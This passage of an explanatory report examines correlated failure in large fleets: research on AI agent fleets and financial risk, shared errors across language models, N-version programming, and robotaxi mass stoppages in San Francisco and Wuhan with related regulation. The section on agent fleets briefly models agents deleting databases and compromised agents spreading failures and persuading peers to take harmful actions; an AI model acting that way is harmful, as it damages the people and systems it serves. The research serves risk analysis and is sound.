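For a very large fleet, this comes to 1/r.

| Units | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 1.4 |

In the example of the 10,000 units with a common-cause share of 10%, the correlation between any two units is also about 0.1. The share of the fleet that stops each day therefore varies about as much as it would in a fleet of only ten independent units. If all 10,000 units were independent, the standard deviation of the number of daily stops would be about 10. In the correlated fleet it is about 313, although no single day is that far from the average, since either about 90 units stop or all of them do.

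An effective number of ten describes how steady the fleet's average is. It does not mean that ten cars would survive a mass failure. The correlation is hard to observe because, in a year without a shared failure, this fleet's records would show a correlation close to zero and an effective number close to 10,000.

### A floor that growth does not lower

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by two economists at the US Federal Reserve (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), applies this reasoning to fleets of AI agents, which are AI models that take actions such as changing code or making payments. It treats the harm from each agent as the sum of a shared shock that strikes all the agents at once, such as a bad model update, and the agent's own harm, which is independent of every other agent's. It measures risk by the average harm in the worst 5% of episodes, a measure banks also use, called expected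 shortfall.

They prove that, as the fleet grows, this worst-case average approaches a fixed value:

(size of the shock × its probability) / 0.05 + the average of the agents' own harm

The formula holds if the shock occurs in at most 5% of episodes. In the paper's example, a shock of size 1 has a 3% probability, and each agent's own harm averages 0.15, so the expected harm per agent is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. Three-fifths of the worst 5% of episodes contain the shock, so the average harm per agent in those worst episodes is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. In a simulation with up to 2,048 agents, this worst-case average settled at 0.752. Without a shared shock, it fell towards the expected harm as the fleet grew.

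The floor of 0.75 is harm per agent, so the total harm in a bad episode still grows in proportion to the fleet. The result follows quickly from the assumptions, and Nagaraj and Lee compare it to an older result about bank loans that all go bad in the same recession. They did not estimate any of the numbers from data, and they call calibration the central open problem. The theorem shows that a large fleet keeps its shared risk, but a regulator can't use it to work out how large that risk is for any real product.

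Nagaraj and Lee's other models are more useful for choosing a remedy. For harm that nobody can undo, such as a deleted database, they assume that a shock makes a fraction *g* of the agents much more likely to cause the harm. In their example, the floor is 0.304 when every agent is exposed. Halving *g* lowers it to 0.157, and removing the dangerous permission from the agents would lower it to 0.01. Monitoring has no effect in this model because they assume that reviewers act only after the damage. They accept that this conclusion weakens if reviewers can block some of these actions in time.

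Agents can also spread a failure to each other. Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many others each compromised agent infects on average. If the average is below one, the outbreak dies out. If it is two, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the fleet, and dividing the fleet into 16 isolated groups cuts that to 5%. The division protects much less if an attacker can start in several groups at once, and it fails if agents in different groups can still message each other. In one example, each compromised agent infects 0.8 others through shared software and persuades 0.4 others to take the harmful action. Neither route could sustain an outbreak alone, but together they raise the average to 1.2, enough for an outbreak that reaches 31% of the fleet.

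Using a different model for every agent does not necessarily remove the floor. In another version of the theory, the agents share no model or tools but imitate each other more in a crisis, passing on 10% of their peers' average harm in calm times and 60% under stress. The worst-case average is then 0.292, compared with an expected harm of 0.173. Nagaraj and Lee call the increase in imitation a conjecture. In an experiment they cite, language models were less likely than human finance professionals to ignore their own information and follow others, but they began to do so when instructed to maximise profit.

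Nagaraj and Lee conclude that authorities should limit dependence on any single AI model before problems occur, which leads towards special rules for dominant suppliers. The theorem alone does not justify such a limit, because the floor depends on the probability of the shock as well as on how many agents it reaches, and a single, very thoroughly tested model might suffer shocks less often than its competitors. The case for diversity also requires that different models fail at different times.

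### Whether different AI models fail separately

Researchers have begun to measure how often models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. On a second set, with more answer choices, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

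Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though their makers had announced no connection. Two products bought from different suppliers may therefore be much less independent than their names suggest.

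The researchers also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants received no interview anywhere, whereas random ranking would have left out only 0.3%. Some of those people were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of the rejections were mistakes. But when one model wrongly rejects a suitable applicant, applying to employers that use other models helps less than it appears to.

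Copies of the same model tend to make the same errors. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small Meta model bet on which of two answers to a question was right. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Increasing the number of copies from 5 to 40 left that figure between 1.4 and 1.5. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%).

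Part of the correlation comes from a standard training stage that teaches models to give answers people prefer. In one family of open models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Mixing Meta's model with one from Alibaba lowered the correlation to about 0.40 and raised the effective number to about 2.2. The experiment used only models of up to 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a quiz built around popular misconceptions. Its exact figures may not carry over to other tasks, but a company that asks ten copies of a model to check each other's work should not count them as ten independent reviewers.

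Both studies look at questions that models get wrong together, but models may do so only because a question is hard. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by comparing each pair's shared wrong answers with how often other models gave the same wrong answers to the same questions. To predict which pairs would fail together without looking at their test results, they collected about 190,000 ordinary answers from 38 models and measured how well a file-compression program could compress two models' answers together, since answers with similar patterns compress well as a pair. They then removed the part of the effect that came only from how often each character appeared.

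Pairs whose patterns differed more had fewer joint failures on all ten test sets. Joint failures beyond chance were 48% lower among the most different fifth of the pairs than among the most similar. Differences in the meaning of the answers did not predict joint failure. The method could be useful to regulators and buyers because it needs no access to a model's inner workings. However, the association is modest (a rank correlation of −0.216) and is clear in only four of the ten test sets when each is analysed separately. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether a system built from such pairs fails less often.

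Separately trained models share errors partly because they learn from similar data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove when retraining helps. If a model's error depends on random choices made during training, training several models on the same data reduces the chance that all of them are wrong. If the data contain no example of a rare case, every model may get it wrong, and only more independent data will reliably help. For example, a case that makes up one in 1,000 examples will be missing from a random sample of 1,000 about 37% of the time, and from a sample of 5,000 less than 1% of the time. Likewise, three robotaxi driving programs trained only in sunny cities may all handle snow badly.

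### Separate versions or one well-tested system

Software engineers tried to solve the problem of shared faults long before modern AI. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, the majority would almost never be wrong. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether versions fail independently.

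Researchers asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar signals whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and was then run on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, while their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened only about 126 times if they had failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed together.

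The students made similar mistakes in the hard parts of the task. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is untrue when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. These shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

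The experiment's counts suggest that separate versions help, although it is often read as showing that they are useless. On average, a single program failed 702 times in a million tests. In a randomly chosen group of three, at least two programs would have failed together about 37 times in a million, so a vote among the three would have failed about one-nineteenth as often as a single program. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have failed together only about once in a million tests. A designer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

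Knight and Leveson warned against relying on N-version programming in life-critical systems until there was more evidence, and stressed that their result might not apply to other programs. Students wrote the programs they tested, which were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused some of them of misdescribing it. A NASA paper, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that at failure rates as low as aviation requires, no experiment could run long enough to show that separate versions fail independently.

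The other objection is cost, since three versions cost about three times as much to write as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write and that people are experimenting with many versions again. Each version still costs money to test and maintain, though. And if the same model writes every version, or several models with correlated errors do, the versions may share more faults than the students' programs did.

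Engineers can reduce the cost of separate versions by writing them only for the most dangerous functions. Knight and Leveson give examples in which disagreement triggers a safe response instead of a vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps. If they disagreed, the system disconnected itself, and the airplane relied on backup procedures to land safely. On Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red. A robotaxi could similarly stop when two programs disagree about an obstacle. In a fleet, however, a bad update to either program could make thousands of cars stop at once.

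One well-tested system has advantages over several. It gets all the miles and all the engineers' attention, and every repair reaches the whole fleet. Splitting 271 million miles equally between two programs would leave each with half the evidence, and a rare fault in either would take twice as long to show up.

A city choosing between one robotaxi operator and two has to weigh the total service it would lose against the harm of losing every car at once. Suppose a single excellent operator has a day-long stoppage of its whole fleet once every ten years. Two weaker operators, with half of the cars each, have one every two years, and a tenth of these stoppages hit both operators at once because of a shared cause, such as a mobile network failure. With two operators, the city loses all its robotaxis only once every 20 years, but it loses half of them almost once a year, and it loses five times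 as much service in total. Two operators are the better choice only if a complete stoppage does more than 18 times the harm of a partial one. That could be true in a city where robotaxis carry patients to hospital or where stopped cars would block every main road, but it is probably untrue where buses and taxis can easily replace them.

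## Preparing for many units to stop at once

Operators will miss some shared causes of failure however carefully they look, so they and cities need a plan for the day when many cars stop together. This happened in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. In both cities, most of the cars apparently behaved as designed, standing still when they could not safely continue on their own.

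### What a safe stop is

A vehicle makes a *safe stop* when it cannot continue its trip. Usually it slows down, pulls over, stops and turns on its hazard lights. Engineers call the resulting state a "minimal risk condition", a term from SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation. A stationary car can't run into anyone, so stopping removes most of the danger from a car that is damaged or can't interpret its surroundings.

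Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly 30 reasons for a safe stop. Some are failures within the operating domain, such as a broken sensor, a lost radio link or sudden fog. In other cases the car reaches the edge of its domain or meets something its designers never considered. They stress that a safe stop is only the least risky state the car can reach and need not be safe, so a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway meets the definition if it had no better option. The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, reports four years of efforts to add a minimum standard to the definition.

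According to Kröger and Brettin, none of the following rules sets out in detail how a car should leave a safe stop. European Union rules let a fully automated vehicle move again only after a person, on board or remote, or the vehicle's own checks have confirmed that the cause of the stop has gone. The international standard ISO 23793-1 always requires a person to take part. In Germany, a remote operator checks the car's proposed manoeuvre. In Switzerland, only a driver on the spot may move a car that can't move itself.

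They drew up decision trees for five of the causes to see what the person would face. The trees came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, so they show which choices arise but not how often. For example, a faulty car may have stopped in a motorway lane. The remote operator can try to move it slowly to the hard shoulder, but the connection may drop halfway, the car may swerve into a faster lane, and nearby drivers don't expect a standing car to move. Leaving it in the lane may be just as dangerous. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive at all where any stop it could make would be unacceptable.

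Their analysis covers private cars, one at a time. They note that the roadside may not have room for several cars from a fleet. If a person has to check each car before it restarts, a hundred stopped cars also need a hundred checks.

### How stopped cars cause harm

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven kinds of incident from news reports and public records, most of them involving stops. In Austin in 2026, a robotaxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until first responders steered the car away. Two entries involve several cars at once. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several robotaxis pulled over where they partly blocked traffic. In San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, about ten stopped at the same time in the lanes of narrow streets and could not clear the road.

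The list omits unreported stops and mileage, so it can't show how often safe stops cause harm. But in most of the listed cases, the stop put people outside the car at risk. Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognise uniforms, gestures and spoken instructions. This would let an officer wave on a single stopped car, but it would help much less when cars stop at dozens of intersections with no officer nearby.

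Ten cars stopped on the same block may leave other drivers no way through, and they can trap each other. Smith noticed this in pictures of the San Francisco blackout and points out that helpers may have to free the cars in a particular order, which may be hard for an operator whose system handles each car separately.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, Fortune reported. The times in the table come from Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026) and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

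| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 noon | The first traffic signals go dark. Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble, by the company's account |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car in the way and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. City dispatchers begin calling its emergency hotline |
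| About 5 pm | Requests for remote assistance rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units. A dispatcher is still on hold at 5:53 |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stuck cars |

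Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but the car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog. Cars waited at intersections for answers and added to the traffic jams.

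Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company classed as needing outside help, an average of about two per car. The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), mistook these stops for cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo says more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some were ordinary waits in traffic. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

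The city identified 42 robotaxi incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped cars blocked public transport, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. These figures are probably too low, because city staff put emergency work before record-keeping. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city had records of at least four.

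Waymo says the trouble began at about 5 pm, but the fire department had already moved a car at 2:20, and dispatchers were calling the hotline from about 3. Phil Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as its cars had problems, and called the event an "operational management failure". Waymo staff told a city hearing in March that they did not cancel trips at once because their protocol was to get riders to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. They had also relied on the utility's estimates for restoring power, which were too optimistic. The reports peaked after the suspension because ending new trips doesn't remove the cars from the streets, so an operator has to act while its cars can still get back to the depot.

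The hotline had also failed during an earlier emergency. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called it five times without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message. On 20 December, they called 31 times, and one person spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. The mayor had to contact the company again.

### How many helpers a fleet needs

Remote assistants respond to a car's queries or suggest what it should do, but only remote drivers take control of it. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo says it uses only assistants.

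The average number of busy helpers is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the hours each request takes. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request every two hours and each answer takes 30 seconds. That makes 500 requests and 250 minutes of work per hour, which keeps about four helpers busy. The operator needs a few more than four because requests bunch together by chance. By the standard formula for such queues, about 62% of requests would have to wait with five helpers, but only 7% with eight.

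In a blackout, each car might request help every ten minutes, and each answer might take a minute. The 6,000 requests an hour would take 100 hours to answer, so the operator would need 100 helpers, 24 times as many as before. With fewer helpers, cars would have to queue for answers. A waiting car sends no further requests, so the queue would stop growing once most of the fleet was standing still.

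| Helpers on duty | Average wait for an answer | Cars standing still, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | None, if requests arrive evenly | 100 |
| 50 | 10 minutes | 550 |
| 25 | 30 minutes | 775 |
| 8 | Nearly 2 hours | 928 |

With the eight helpers who were enough on a normal day, more than 900 cars would be standing still within about ten minutes.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars in early 2026, or one for every 43 cars. At the calm rate in the example, 3,000 cars would keep 12 or 13 assistants busy, so 70 would seem more than enough. At the blackout rate, the 829 cars in the affected area alone would need 83. Outsiders cannot repeat this calculation with the true rates, because all seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to disclose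 how often their cars need help.

A shortage of helpers can also delay emergency services. Waymo told the city hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed answers on its emergency hotline. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can add to the delays. A car that blocks an ambulance should be at the front of the queue, and Waymo says it has since introduced a way to set such priorities. But rushing the answers could be dangerous. Federal accident investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

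### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan for a different reason. On the evening of 31 March, police received reports that many of them were stuck in the middle of the road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from a passenger whose car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. Customer service did not answer the passenger's calls, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency system responded. Its doors could open, but the passenger stayed inside because of the traffic.

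Police, Baidu and the press have given different amounts of detail about the event.

- **Cause.** Police blamed a "system failure" and said that the cause was still under investigation, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Baidu did not respond to Reuters, but an automated message in the passenger's car mentioned a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication with the company's servers more likely than a fault in the driving software. A hundred days later, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, stated as fact that the cars had lost contact with the cloud and that this had triggered the safe stop. It named no source for this explanation, which fits the other evidence but is not an official finding.
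- **Number of cars.** A traffic police officer said that at least 100 cars were affected. The later article put the number at 80 to 100.
- **Collisions.** The police statement, as Reuters reported it, did not mention collisions. Online videos showed cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. Chivers (2026), in *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm*, cites a report in WIRED of at least three accidents, and says that cars often halted in the fast lane.
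- **Injuries.** Wang found no reports of any.

Accounts of the aftermath also conflict. Wang wrote that, according to customer service, operations in Wuhan had resumed. 凤凰网科技 reported that customer service confirmed a suspension of the whole area on 1 April. It also reported that service had still not returned on 9 July, when most of the cars were under covers in remote car parks.

The two cities needed different remedies. In San Francisco the connection evidently worked for most cars, because they drove on once they had an answer, so more helpers would have shortened the jams. In Wuhan, if the press account is right, extra helpers could have done little while the cars were out of contact.

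### Whether stopping prevented injuries

Fortune (2025) reported that a passenger whose Waymo ride failed during the blackout defended the cars as "better safe than sorry". Waymo similarly says its cars wait because they should not enter an intersection when it is unsafe. A wrong decision there can kill someone, while a wait of a few minutes usually only delays people.

The strength of this defence depends on how often the remote assistants told a car not to cross. If they almost always said yes, the waiting prevented very few crashes. Waymo gave the regulator the number of stops but not how often the assistants said no. Its response suggests that many of the checks were unnecessary, because the company said it had introduced them out of caution during its early deployment and was now refining them "to match our current scale". The harm from waiting also rises with the number of cars, because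 a long queue of stopped cars can delay an ambulance by 40 minutes, which may itself be fatal.

The defence is weaker in Wuhan. It may be right for a car to stop when it loses its connection, but a ring road lane is a dangerous place to stop. Kröger and Brettin write that people don't usually consider it safe to stop in a motorway lane. However, pulling over can also injure people. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian beneath it as it tried to pull over after a collision.

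### Making cars less dependent on the network

A robotaxi with enough onboard software and sensors could reach a safe parking place without help. A June 2026 draft of China's mandatory standard for automated driving requires something close to this. According to 凤凰网科技, when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must carry out a reasonable control strategy and may not leave the problem to remote staff. An operator could argue that stopping in the lane is reasonable. A regulator could settle the point by cutting cars' connections in tests and checking whether they clear the road.

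Waymo has concentrated on reducing how often its cars ask for help. A sudden rise in requests about traffic lights that have lost power now triggers an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there cross more decisively. A Waymo director told the city hearing that the cars no longer need to ask for help at such lights (quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026)). This would probably have prevented much of the trouble on 20 December. But it also removes a human check from every such crossing, so a software error is less likely to be caught. And the blackout notice can reach the cars only while the network works. Smith asks whether Waymo's cars can switch between several mobile networks or use something other than mobile service.

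Neither change prepares a fleet for every kind of surprise. A flood or wildfire smoke, for example, could cause a spike in requests unrelated to traffic signals.

### Reserve staff and federal rules

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to regulate remote operations and make sure companies have backup staff for catastrophic failures. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), she and Koopman also call for extra permits for fleets above a certain size. Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. The average connection delay between car and assistant ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and each company had decided for itself how much delay was safe. In March, Markey (2026) urged the regulator to investigate.

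An early version of a California bill, described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 1246* (2026), would have required at least one remote worker for every five robotaxis. For 3,000 cars, that would be 600 people on duty instead of 70. An inspector could easily check this ratio, and in the example of 1,000 cars it would provide 200 workers, twice as many as the blackout required. But on a normal day only about four of the 200 would be busy, and Kröger and Brettin warn that people who suddenly have to work hard after a long quiet period are likely to make more errors.

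The final law drops the ratio. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the text, which requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they predict in their own planning, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. A rule based on peak demand fits the problem better than a fixed ratio, but it relies on companies to predict the peak. Waymo called the December blackout a "novel challenge", so it would probably have predicted too low a peak before that day. The law also excuses slow responses when a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control cuts off the cars, which is when they most need to manage without remote help.

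### Towing and access for emergency services

A crew has to retrieve each car that can't restart. If each retrieval takes half an hour and the operator has ten crews, the 63 retrievals in San Francisco would take a little over three hours. Retrieving all 829 cars in the area would take about 41 hours. Extra crews would help, but the operator gains more by making sure that few cars need retrieving.

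Conklin (2026) reports in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that, when the bill was before the state Assembly, California law did not require companies to help on the spot when their cars caused an obstruction. San Francisco's emergency director told the hearing that city crews had become "a default roadside assistance", and Waymo accepted that it relied too much on them. From July 2028, companies must send technicians immediately after a crash or when emergency officials ask. In a fleet-wide failure that may obstruct traffic or emergency services, they must also tell local authorities at once where their cars are and what condition they are in. An early version of the bill would have required technicians to arrive within 20 minutes in 90% of cases. The final law leaves response times to guidelines that the Department of Motor Vehicles must write by the day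 the law takes effect.

Firefighters who meet a stuck robotaxi first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's microphone. If the company's staff can't move the car remotely, they may release it so that the firefighters can drive it away. During a mass stoppage, firefighters trying to speak to the company wait in the same queue as the cars. Since July 2026, California has required companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds and to order their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of a message from officials.

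Some robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals. The 2028 law requires remote staff to be able to put such cars in neutral, move them as officials direct or switch them off. If the network is down, remote staff can't do any of this, so emergency crews would also need a way to release the car by hand.

### Planning for an earthquake

An earthquake could combine the problems of both cities by cutting power and mobile service at the same time. It could also damage roads, start fires and force people to evacuate along streets where robotaxis have stopped. Koopman said after the blackout that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake.

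San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that expand as each company's fleet grows. Companies would draft and test the plans with local agencies, first in tabletop exercises and then, if a city asks, on the road. They would also have to give cities data on the number, duration and location of past stops, most of which Waymo treats as confidential. Waymo argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the state's current rulemaking should address. The city replied that companies cooperate best while a permit decision is pending.

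San Diego's transit operator objected to Waymo's expansion while a permit decision was pending. It cited the blackout and feared that stopped cars would block its buses and trolley tracks. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, and Waymo described its response teams and how it would communicate with riders. Staff then approved the expansion in August 2026. They ruled that the transit operator's objection was not a valid ground for protest because the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars are safe on the road.

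## Limiting and staging the growth of robot fleets

An operator that copes with ten stopped cars may not cope with a thousand, so regulators also need to control how fast a fleet grows. Most limit either the number of vehicles or where they may operate. A stricter method is *staged deployment*, in which the operator may take each step in expanding the fleet only after the previous one has gone well. The table compares the main limits on robotaxis.

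| Where | Limit | What allows further growth | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, for vehicles that don't meet federal standards | 2,500 a year per maker | A new application after two years at most | Zoox holds an exemption until July 2028 |
| Nevada | 5,000 cars for Tesla and 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari in the first 12 months | No test announced | The state approved all three in August 2026 |
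| California | 18 counties for Waymo, with no announced number of cars | Approval of a larger area | The state approved the 18 counties in August 2026 |
| Washington, D.C. | 200 cars per company and 800 in total | A new bill | A committee rejected the bill in November 2026 |
| China | No new licences from April 2026 | The end of a national safety review | Some cities began to issue licences again by July |

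### The American limit of 2,500 vehicles

U.S. federal safety standards were written for cars with human drivers, so they require parts such as brake pedals and rear-view mirrors. A company that builds a robotaxi without them needs a temporary exemption. Under the U.S. Code, the transport secretary may grant one if the vehicle is at least as safe overall as a vehicle that meets the standards and the exemption is in the public interest. The exemption can cover at most 2,500 vehicles sold in any 12-month period and last at most two years, after which the company has to apply again.

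This limit depends on how a car is built, not on how well its software drives. Waymo's cars still have steering wheels and pedals, so the company could put about 4,000 of them on the road without an exemption.

On 30 July 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) gave Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, the first exemption for a robotaxi with no manual controls, according to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. Zoox had 105 vehicles at that time, Carrier Management (2026) reported, so the exemption's annual limit was almost 24 times the size of its fleet.

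The conditions attached to the exemption restrict Zoox more than the number of vehicles it allows. The vehicles may not run in bad weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight, and trained remote assistants must be available at all times. Zoox must also tell the agency about major software and hardware releases. NHTSA (2026) will issue "Operational Authorizations" that it can widen as the technology matures. This is close to staged deployment, but the agency's summary of the decision does not specify any measurable result that Zoox must achieve to get a wider authorization.

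Some members of Congress want a much higher limit. A draft bill by Guthrie, a House committee chairman, would raise it to 90,000 vehicles a year and let exemptions last five years, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. One maker could then deploy 450,000 such vehicles under a single exemption, compared with 5,000 now. The SELF DRIVE Act, the main bill on automated vehicles, passed a subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 (The Lobby, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported that the full committee had not agreed on the act and had meanwhile passed a related vehicle bill without major provisions on automated driving.

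NHTSA could make the limit irrelevant without help from Congress, because a vehicle that meets the standards needs no exemption. In *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, the agency lists the standards it is updating and predicts that exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it has finished. The list includes seven of the eight standards from which Zoox needed exemptions, all but the one on window glass. The agency's proposal for the lighting standard was open for comment until 26 November, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*. If NHTSA completes this work, the federal limit on robotaxis without steering wheels will disappear in practice without anyone having decided that very large fleets of them are safe.

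The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles instead allowed 1,500 passenger vehicles of each type a year, so a maker with two approved types could deploy 3,000 a year. Neither the American nor the European limit restricts how many vehicles work in one city, which matters most when they block the streets.

### Nevada's limits on Tesla, Waymo and Zoox

Nevada's transport regulator raised Tesla's limit from 10 cars to 5,000 in less than four weeks. Tesla had applied on 5 June 2026 to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in the Las Vegas area. On 27 July the regulator issued an interim order for 10, according to The Next Web's *Tesla asked Las Vegas for 5,000 robotaxis and Nevada granted 10*. The order confined the cars to the area around the Strip, kept them off roads with speed limits above 45 miles an hour and required human supervision. Fortune (2026) reported that the permit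 also barred pickups within a quarter mile of the airport.

This looked like the start of a gradual approach, because the Nevada Transportation Authority had treated Zoox the same way. Its *Order and Permit* (2025) let Zoox run at most 65 vehicles and barred it from charging for rides. In July 2026 the regulator raised the limit to 100 and allowed fares. By August Zoox had driven more than three million miles in Las Vegas and carried nearly a million passengers.

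On 20 August the commissioners approved all 5,000 cars for Tesla's first 12 months. The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) also approved 1,000 each for Waymo and Aviari Services. Aviari appears to hold the permit for Uber, since InsideEVs lists Uber with the same number. If Tesla had started driving its ten cars on the day of the interim order, and driven each as far as Waymo drives its cars, they would have covered about 38,000 miles by 20 August.

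The limits don't reflect the companies' safety records. Waymo had about 700 times Tesla's unsupervised mileage, yet Tesla's limit is five times as high. The state's fees may partly explain this. Under the early 2024 version of the Nevada Administrative Code's *Issuance of permit* rule, any limit on a permit depends on the application fee the company paid.

Tesla's limit may not slow it down. Its representatives said they would be "extremely happy and satisfied" to deploy up to 2,500 cars in the next year, and its chief engineer for the Cybercab called 5,000 "a ceiling". The regulator still has some control, because companies need its approval before changing where or under what conditions they operate. But the regulator announced no crash rate or other result that would decide the limit after the first year.

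### Limits for a city or an area

Robotaxi fleets affect cities directly, but cities often have little power over them. Colorado law prevents cities from regulating automated driving, so Denver cannot license the cars or require data about them, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. Waymo launched there in September 2026 with 60 cars in 50 square miles and hopes to cover the whole metropolitan area. Its state permit classifies the cars as "luxury limousines" because the state had no form for automated vehicles. *Autonomous Vehicle Network Companies*, in the Nevada Revised Statutes, similarly restricts what local governments may regulate. The county around Las Vegas complained that robotaxis affected its fire service and airport but that it had no formal say in the permits.

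Congress could also reduce the powers of states. An early draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would have stopped them from banning the manufacture or sale of an automated vehicle whose maker had prepared a safety case, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It is unclear whether this would have overridden state limits on the number of robotaxis in service. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, objected that the draft allowed commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

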